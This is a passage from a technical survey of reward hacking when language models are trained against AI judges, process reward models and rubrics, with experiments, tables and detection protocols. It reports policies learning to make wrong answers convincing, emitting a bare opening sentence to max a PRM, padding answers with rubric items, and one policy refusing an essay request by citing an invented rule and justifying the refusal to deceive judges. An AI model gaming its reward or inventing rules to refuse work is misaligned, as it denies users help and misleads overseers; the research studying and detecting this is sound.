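The model being trained also judged the answers, so the judge was not frozen in the sense used elsewhere in this reference, and the pass rate might have risen because the judge became more lenient. To test this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the starting model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers had become more convincing. In another control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, which suggests that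 rewarding the judge's approval had inflated the pass rate.

The size of the gap depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is its accuracy, then

pass rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

Before training, this was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, which makes it 1 − a. That limit is simple arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 1. The more interesting result is how close training came to it:

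| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B model, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a short structured reply. This kept accuracy low and left room for the gap to grow. The main result therefore describes a policy that is usually wrong, which is most likely on problems near the limit of its ability. A small gap is only partly reassuring. With reasoning allowed, there were few wrong answers after training, but the judge still accepted 54% of them.

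Inflation does not always happen. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B and five random seeds, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and stayed about level in the other two. Inflation also occurred without suppressed reasoning or any training, on programming problems where a 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own attempts. When Zhou selected the program the judge rated highest out of 16, instead of taking a single one, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the share that passed hidden tests grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

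### Errors that mislead other judges

If the policy had found a quirk of its own judge, an unrelated judge should have caught the errors. Zhou gave the 4B model's answers to judges that had played no part in its training and measured how many of the wrong ones they accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own) | 65% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
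| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

The errors transferred to both other model families, but Llama's error rate rose by 9 percentage points, compared with 26 for the policy's own judge. Some of what the policy learned was therefore specific to that judge.

Zhou also trained a Qwen policy on the verdicts of a Llama judge. This is closer to training against a frozen judge, because the policy and the judge were separate models. The final gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.40, smaller than with self-judging but still large.

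### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject any answer it was unsure about, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. With this commit-first rule, the false-positive rate was 1.2%. Both rates were measured after training, on a sample of 128 questions, and 1.2% is about one wrong answer accepted.

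A judge that solves the problems independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The observed false-positive rate of 71.9% is about ten times that limit, so the judge cannot have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions said. Zhou concludes that the policy's answer was anchoring the judge's.

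Having the judge solve the problem before it saw the policy's answer worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. A Llama judge also improved greatly when it had to answer first, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers.

Some of the improvement may come from giving the judge room to do the arithmetic, rather than from reducing anchoring. The ordinary judge had to return a structured verdict of at most 256 tokens. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems without seeing the policy's answer could reason first and use up to 2,048 tokens. A fairer test would show the ordinary judge the policy's answer but give it the same room to reason.

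Zhou also used the blind solutions as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the policy had not learned to fool it. Accuracy stayed about the same, but even rewarding truly correct answers had raised it by only 0.03 in this short training, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well a policy would learn from the new reward.

The judge must also be able to solve the task. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Reusing one solution from the judge for every rollout of a prompt saves computation, but if that solution is wrong, the judge penalises every correct rollout and rewards any that share its mistake. Zhou notes that answering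 first gives less protection when the judge and the policy tend to make the same errors, as two models from one family might.

### Process reward models as the training reward

A policy can earn high scores from a process reward model (PRM) while getting almost every answer wrong, even though scoring every step should make it harder to earn credit for a bad argument. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Under Attack* when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

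To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase its solutions to new problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained one, but the trained policy's score fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing thus removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395). The researchers attribute that 43% to style and the rest to content. But the remaining gain is not evidence of correct reasoning, since the policy still got nearly every training problem wrong.

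Testing the PRM on ordinary solutions would not have predicted this drop. Rephrasing such solutions lowered a larger Skywork PRM's score by an average of only 0.02. This makes it less likely that rephrasing alone caused the drop and suggests that training had pushed the policy towards wording the PRM overvalued.

A second PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, failed differently. Within 100 training steps, the policy was earning the maximum reward with zero accuracy by writing only one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the score of the weakest reasoning step, so a real attempt at a hard problem risked a low reward, while this opening contained no mistake to penalise. The same PRM had resisted a direct search for token strings that would raise its scores.

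Agrawal and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy with an answer checker and another with a PRM whose step scores they multiplied together. On GSM8K, the policy trained with the checker scored 71.1% and the one trained with the PRM scored 31.2%. Gupta and Joshi list this as a fall from 71.11 to 31.16, but the figures come from separate training runs. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 92.3% and 92.0%, so training with the PRM does not always lead to a much lower score.

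The PRM helped even when the checker gave no useful signal. After training on competition problems that it had failed completely, the small policy scored 64.5% on GSM8K with the PRM and 49.4% with the checker. VeriGate, the proposed method, therefore uses the PRM only when every rollout in a group fails, and the checker otherwise. It also scores each token by the quality of the steps that follow it. The small policy scored 72.1% with this method. Keeping the multiplied scores but adding the same restriction gave 71.0%, so most of the recovery came from limiting when the PRM was used.

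These errors transferred to a second judge less readily than those in Zhou's experiment. On hard problems, the policy trained on the PRM's scores averaged 0.51 with that PRM but 0.03 with another, Math-Shepherd. The VeriGate policy scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, with about the same share of right answers. A second judge would have exposed the problem here, while in Zhou's experiment it would have approved many of the errors that the first judge approved.

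### Whether to show the judge the reasoning

A policy scored only on its answers can get one right with reasoning that doesn't support it. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, measured how often this happens on questions about images. In one of their examples, the model works out that X is −11 and then gives the correct answer, 10. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, using an answer checker alone or with an extra reward for the reasoning, and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

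| Training reward | Right answers | Right answers with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Answer checker only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Checker and PRM | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Checker and judge scoring each rollout | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Checker and judge ranking correct rollouts | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The answer checker raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost all of the gain came from answers that the model's own reasoning contradicted or failed to support. It worked best to have a judge, gpt-oss-20b, rank only the rollouts that had passed the answer check. The ranking adds or subtracts at most half a point, so a right answer earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one earns nothing, however persuasive its reasoning.

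The evidence for better reasoning is weaker than the evidence for better answers. A language model checked the reasoning for consistency, but only by testing whether its conclusion matched the final answer. A policy could therefore pass by arguing smoothly from a false premise to its answer. The ranking judge received only text, so it could not tell whether the policy had misread the image.

When a program can check the answer, the safest way to use the reasoning is to have a judge read it only to choose among right answers, or among wrong ones when every rollout fails. Persuasive reasoning then can't make a wrong answer score above a right one. Showing the judge the reasoning is riskier when the judge's opinion is the only reward, particularly if the judge is no stronger than the policy. A developer can first test the judge on the policy's own answers, with and without the reasoning, and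 compare J, since overall agreement can rise while J falls.

### Questions with no single right answer

The commit-first rule requires a way to tell whether two answers match. Zhou tested it as a training reward only on mathematics and left open-ended writing to future work. Programming is an intermediate case, because many different programs can solve the same problem. For programming, the judge committed to a sketch of an algorithm before assessing each program. A gap of 0.23 remained for the 8-billion-parameter judge, which suggests that the rule is less effective without an exact match.

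A judge that writes its own summary before assessing another one gives itself a reference answer, which can mislead it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing a judge the original article made more of the judge's complaints correct, but adding a good reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. There are many good ways to summarise an article, so a summary can differ from the reference without being wrong. A reference did help on questions with one right answer.

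*References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for general instruction-following. Judges with high-quality reference answers were more accurate than judges without them, and training on their verdicts produced better models. But a judge that commits to its own answer lacks the outside help these judges had. The weaker judges used references from leading models, and the stronger ones benefited from references that people had written.

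Zhou suggests that for open-ended tasks the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer. Kumar and colleagues offer some support for this, since listing a task's requirements reduced false complaints more than any other information they gave the judge. The rubric's quality also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubrics drew on reference answers and 32.0 when they did not. Even with a good rubric, the judge has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. It can check whether a medical answer gives the dose named in the rubric, but if the criterion asks for a sound explanation, a convincing but unsound one may pass.

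## Whether a stronger judge removes the problem

A judge that passes convincing but unsound answers could be replaced with a stronger one, which can mean one that is larger, reasons before scoring, or is more accurate on a fixed set of labelled answers. In experiments from 2026, these had different effects. Policies took longer to exploit larger judges but still exploited them. Some judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that a much bigger judge also rated highly, though at least one of those policies had learned to deceive both judges. Accuracy on a fixed test set often didn't predict which judge would train the best policy.

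### Judges trained to copy a gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same basic design as Gao and colleagues, with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its whole-number scores from 0 to 9 supplied about 164,000 training examples. The team then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores.

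The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation). The team then trained them with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for the right score, 0.89 for a score 3 points off and −1 for an unusable output. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly, and cut unusable outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. The team built no reasoning judge above 8 billion parameters because of the cost.

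The team trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against the frozen judges for up to 1,200 steps. All three already followed instructions before this training. The reward was the judge's expected score. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts. With a reasoning judge, the team needed as many computers to run the judge as to train the policy.

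### Larger judges delay the decline

The policies hacked every non-reasoning judge. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later, as Gao and colleagues had found with older models. But even the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was larger than any of the policies, did not prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the team tried with that judge and the Llama policy.

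A larger judge therefore lets developers train usefully for more steps, provided they know when to stop. The experiment covers only a roughly eightfold range of judge sizes, so it doesn't rule out that a far larger non-reasoning judge would remain reliable for a whole run.

### A policy that deceived the gold judge

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. On a graph of these scores, the problem would have seemed solved. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak score than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then declined.

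Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge had stopped doing what users asked. In one example, the user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing an invented rule that banned this kind of writing. It then marked its response as finished and added a passage that presented the refusal as correct. The gold judge's reasoning treated the rule as real and the refusal as therefore right, and it gave the answer a 9. The team read more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

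The judge's instructions already warned it about answers written to win a high score, because early trials had produced some. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it. Anyone who relied on the gold judge to monitor training would have missed it too.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the deceptive policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6%, between DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), which are both far more capable models. On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, it scored 39.1%.

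The other two policies did not match these benchmark results, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. The evidence of systematic deception is therefore strongest for Llama, where it appeared in two policies. The team trained the second Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, which took about six times as long. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both. Its answers included made-up requirements that they then met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and mark down the competing answer.

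### Why the reasoning judges gave different results

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out which factor mattered. In the table, agreement with the gold judge is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Hacked |
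| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Hacked |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Hacked |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Hacked |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Hacked |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | High gold scores |

Judges that learned to reason through GRPO, without first imitating the gold judge, led to the same decline as non-reasoning judges. Rubrics did not prevent hacking either. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both in its own training and while scoring the policy. This gave it the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still hacked it. Longer reasoning did help. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43,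 200 and 982 tokens before each score, and the policies did better under the gold judge as the effort rose.

Agreement with the gold judge does not explain these results. Three judges had agreement of about 86, but one produced hacking, one a mixed result and one high gold scores. The distilled judges may have copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool one could fool the other. But the deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which the judges were not trained to imitate, so several models share some of the weakness. Careful reasoning may also block simple tricks and leave the policy to find one that works even on a careful judge. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the judges that reasoned at greatest length had all learned from the model that did the final scoring.

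### How much of the reward is undeserved

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) replaced the single gold judge with a panel of three (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to reduce dependence on any one model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and compared two frozen training judges. The weak judge was gpt-4o-mini, which Yang and colleagues also used, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which had been Liu's gold judge.

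On the untrained policy's answers, gpt-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in each domain. gpt-4o-mini, the weaker judge, erred mostly by giving undeserved credit, especially in science, where 19.8% of its verdicts did so and 4.4% withheld deserved credit.

To see what training was teaching the policy, the team compared its answers at checkpoints 25 steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

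exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members say the answer does not meet the criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy gains credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

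| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, the weak judge was giving about two-thirds of its new credit for things no panel member could find in the answer. Larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the pattern was not limited to a small policy.

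The rise is more informative than the level. Even if a policy had stopped changing, an inconsistent judge would sometimes credit a criterion it had rejected before, often mistakenly. Some of the steady 15–28% under the strong judge may therefore be noise rather than anything the policy learned. On the other hand, the measure leaves out any case in which even one panel member was fooled. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

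Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450. The policy trained with the weak judge was over-optimised but still better than the starting model. The self-internalization gap, a measure based on the policy's own token probabilities, peaked at about the same time as the panel's scores.

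### Weak and strong judges make the same kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three groups. The examples here are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a blood test and the reason for it, but the answer only recommends the test. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning about a drug interaction, but the answer only says to take care with medicines. |
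| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires a specific cause of a disease, but the answer discusses its causes in general. |

In these runs, the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same for both. The proportions also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. The categories are broad, though, and language models sorted the mistakes into them, which may make the two judges look more alike than they are.

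All three mistakes reward the policy for writing answers that mention every rubric item without fully stating any of them. None of these mistakes requires an invented rule.

### When the rubric is wrong

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer when the rubric leaves something out. Under the autumn-leaves rubric described earlier, for example, an answer with all four facts earns full marks even if it also contains five false statements. A stronger judge can't correct this, since the rubric gives it no way to deduct points for false statements.

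A developer can find judge error by keeping the rubric and using better judges, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. Rubric error needs a different test, in which the developer keeps the better judges but removes the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues ran this test on the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, their panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%.

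The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the pattern to the rubrics, which give 90.2% of their total weight to criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way in which it might mislead. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

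Longer answers contain more claims, and so more false ones. When the policy's answer to a prompt met more of the "include this" criteria, it tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not change. The rubric seems to have encouraged the policy to make more claims without making each one more likely to be false. These are correlations, and the team did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

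The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for the comparison without a rubric. The team told the panel to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions disadvantage a policy that has learned to write long lists. They may well be right for medical advice, but no doctors compared the answers. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to avoiding faults, the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

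A stronger training judge also reduced this problem but did not remove it. In the four main runs, overall quality dropped by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one in science.

The wording of the question also affects the rubric. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a vague question about safe testosterone levels. A simple rewrite asked for the figure in a named medical guideline, and the resulting rubric required that figure. All four of the policy's sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO would have had nothing to learn from. The QUBRIC method instead builds a scenario around points that strong models had made in their answers. For the same question, 10 of the 13 resulting criteria separated better answers from worse ones. With the same 235-billion-parameter judge, a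 policy trained on rewritten questions scored 76.5 on Arena-Hard's harder prompts, compared with 68.6 for one trained on the originals.

A flawed rubric can still be a better guide than a single overall score. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used language models and small checking programs to score answers against a checklist drawn from each instruction. Of the methods tested, only training on these scores improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks in the study.

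### Whether test accuracy predicts usefulness in training

Developers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. Liu's table gives a reason for caution, since the policies hacked the judge with the highest agreement. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares judges' agreement on fixed answers with their performance in training.

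Most of their judges were probes. A probe runs a frozen language model over the question, the answer and one criterion without generating text. A small classifier then uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. They trained the classifiers on labels from GPT-4o. They then used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, and GPT-4o graded the result. Test agreement is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and is 1 for a perfect judge.

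| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every judge improved the policy, which had started at 0.232, but the most accurate judge produced the worst of the trained policies. A judge of the same size that wrote out its verdicts agreed far less with GPT-4o but produced a better policy. The best policy came from the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, which needed less than a tenth of the computing time of the judge with written verdicts.

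The ranking of the judges is uncertain because each was used to train only one policy, the final test had only 100 questions, and most of the intervals overlap widely. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. In a blind comparison, a human reader preferred the best policy to the untrained model on 72 questions and the untrained model on 6. This comparison supports the overall improvement, but not the ranking.

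Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter probe did badly because it gave almost every answer full marks. In eight groups of four answers from step 800, the probe scored every answer above 0.95, and the standard deviation of scores within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. GRPO magnifies such small differences, so the policy may have been learning from noise.

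However, these answers come from late in training, when a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would also be getting full marks. GPT-4o gave one of this policy's answers a score of 0, and that answer contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, which fits with the policy having exploited the judge. Near-identical scores could therefore be a cause of the failure or a symptom of it. Comparing the spread of scores at the start of training would help to show which.

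### Tied scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used the same judge throughout but varied how finely it could score. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With five equally weighted true-or-false criteria, only six totals are possible, so at least two of the eight rollouts in a group must tie. Rating the same five criteria from 0 to 10 allows 51 totals.

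The ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight of the team's settings. According to gpt-oss-120b, they also produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, which is only slightly better than chance. With the stronger training judge, gpt-oss-20b, they produced the better policy in 7 out of 8. But they also made this judge's individual verdicts less accurate in all four settings, as measured against the majority view of three stronger models. A judge can thus become less accurate but more useful if it separates answers it would otherwise have scored the same. Most of the gains were small. One of the larger ones raised a policy's score on research questions from 0.557 to 0.589.

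The same experiments complicate the case for reasoning before scoring. Zhang and colleagues asked judges to write a short critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the critique came after the verdict, and the advantage was clearest with the weaker, 3-billion-parameter judge. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. This can't explain why a verdict followed by a critique did better than a verdict alone. A model writes from left to right, so a critique written after the verdict can't change it, and the difference must come from the altered instructions or from chance.

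### Lenient judges, strict judges and a judge swap

A single accuracy figure also hides which way a judge errs. In the QUBRIC study, Zhang and colleagues compared five judges with human decisions on 100 criteria. Four of them show the range:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |
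| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |

Qwen3-235B agrees with the human labels slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it wrongly passed 16 criteria, while Sonnet wrongly passed 1. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false positives did far more damage than false negatives, so Sonnet might be safer to train against. The team that compared the judges did not test this by training policies against all of them. The human labellers could also see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their labels.

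QUBRIC replaced its usual training judge, Qwen3-235B, with an open model of 32 billion parameters and reports that the policy's quality was essentially unchanged. It attributes this to the way its criteria are written. A criterion such as "explains that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding" contains the fact to look for, whereas "gives an accurate explanation" leaves the judge to work out what is accurate. Judges agreed with one another more often on criteria that contained the fact, although the comparison included only 59 criteria that did not.

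Switching between gpt-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, made a large difference to Mahmoud's policies. The two results are compatible if a judge needs enough ability to apply its criteria reliably and extra ability helps little. Easier criteria would then require less ability. But the experiments used different policies, questions and rubrics, so this is a hypothesis to test.

Xie and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by the quality of the policy it trains. This requires an evaluator that the policy has not learned to deceive, and a trial long enough for the worst behaviour to appear. The gold scores of Liu's policies did not start rising quickly until step 700 or later.

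## Detecting the divergence with an independent check

To check whether a policy is still improving, a developer needs a measurement whose errors differ from the training judge's, because a check with the same weakness will miss the errors the policy exploits. The check could use new prompts, another judge, a judge from another model family, an answer key or human raters. Each of these removes part of what the check shares with the training reward.

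### New prompts, same judge

The easiest check is to keep some prompts out of training and have the training judge score the policy's answers to them. Bhattarai and colleagues did this with their science questions. On unseen questions, the trained policy earned 71.7% of the available rubric points, up from 26.1% for the starting model. A policy that had only memorised answers to its training prompts would not have improved this much on new ones.

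However, gpt-oss-20b supplied both the training rewards and these held-out scores. If it scores answers too highly for a confident tone, it will also do so on new prompts. By its scores, the 8-billion-parameter policy came close to gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model. The policy may have become that good at these questions, or it may have learned to write answers that this judge overrates. Bhattarai and colleagues say that they have no measurements from other judges or from people, and that their held-out scores do not rule out hacking specific to the judge.

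The better evidence comes from tests graded against answer keys instead of by the judge. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But these gains are much smaller than the 46-point rise in the judge's score, and the tests check final answers, not the explanations that the rubrics reward.

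Mahmoud and colleagues show that the training judge's scores can mislead even on held-out prompts. They tracked its score on 300 such prompts, and in all four main runs it was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before. In two of those runs, scores from their panel of stronger judges had already peaked and fallen by then, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the best held-out score would have kept one from after the peak.

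### Two judges on the same answers

Yang and colleagues tracked their policies with two judges, the training judge (gpt-4o-mini) and a gold judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that played no part in training. Every 20 steps, the policy answered a set of evaluation prompts, and both judges graded the answers. The medical policy answered 1,000 difficult prompts from HealthBench. The reported results for the science policy cover 368 questions that were not in its training data. None of the evaluation criteria appeared in the training rubrics.

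The gold score therefore differs from the training reward in its prompts, its rubrics and its judge, which also comes from another company. Because both judges grade the same answers against the same evaluation rubrics, any difference between their scores must come from the judges. The protocol tracks four measures:

- The gold score is the gold judge's score on the evaluation prompts, and serves as the best available estimate of quality.
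- The proxy–gold gap is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's score on the same answers.
- The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the gold judge marks as unmet.
- The in-domain reward is the training judge's score on the training prompts with the full rubric. It shows whether the policy is still learning what training rewards.

The gap can understate disagreement, because credit that the training judge wrongly withholds cancels out some of the credit it wrongly gives. This made little difference at step 600 of the medical run, where the training judge passed 87.7% of the criteria with positive weights and the gold judge passed 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. The overclaim fraction was 41.5% and the reverse error occurred on only 2.5% of criteria, so nearly all the disagreement was in the policy's favour.

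Yang and colleagues ran the protocol on ordinary training before testing their remedy, which randomly drops criteria from the rubric. In the medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

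| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gold score | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Average proxy–gold gap, steps 400–600 | 40.3 points | 37.2 points |
| Average overclaim fraction, steps 400–600 | 40.4% | 37.3% |
| Average in-domain reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 94.8% |

The in-domain reward was 98%, so a developer who looked only at the training judge's scores would have had no reason to go back to step 240.

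The medical decline of 3 points is less certain than the science decline of 17 points. Each comes from a single run, and the highest of about 30 noisy measurements is likely to be a little above the true value, which exaggerates any later fall. This effect matters for the medical decline but could not explain one as large as the science decline.

### Whether the gold judge could be at fault

The gold judge makes mistakes too, so Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap. A harsh gold judge would produce a large gap even if the policy had exploited nothing. They rely instead on the direction in which the scores move. Suppose the gold score at step t is

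G(t) = Q(t) + b(t)

where Q is true quality and b is the gold judge's bias. Between two checkpoints, the change in G is the change in Q plus the change in b. If the bias is fixed, the change in b is zero, so a falling gold score means falling quality, however large the bias is. A fixed bias in the training judge can't produce the divergence either, since it would shift that judge's whole curve by the same amount.

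The argument fails if the gold judge's bias changes as the policy changes. Suppose the gold judge takes 10 points off any answer crowded with headings, whether or not the headings do any harm. If the share of such answers rises from 20% to 50%, the average penalty rises from 2 points to 5, and the gold score falls by 3 points with no loss of quality. That would be enough to explain the medical decline. Explaining the science decline this way would require a penalty of more than 21 points on nearly every answer.

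Yang and colleagues accept that their test can't exclude this case, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the untreated policy wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Anyone can confirm this by reading the answers, without relying on the gold judge.

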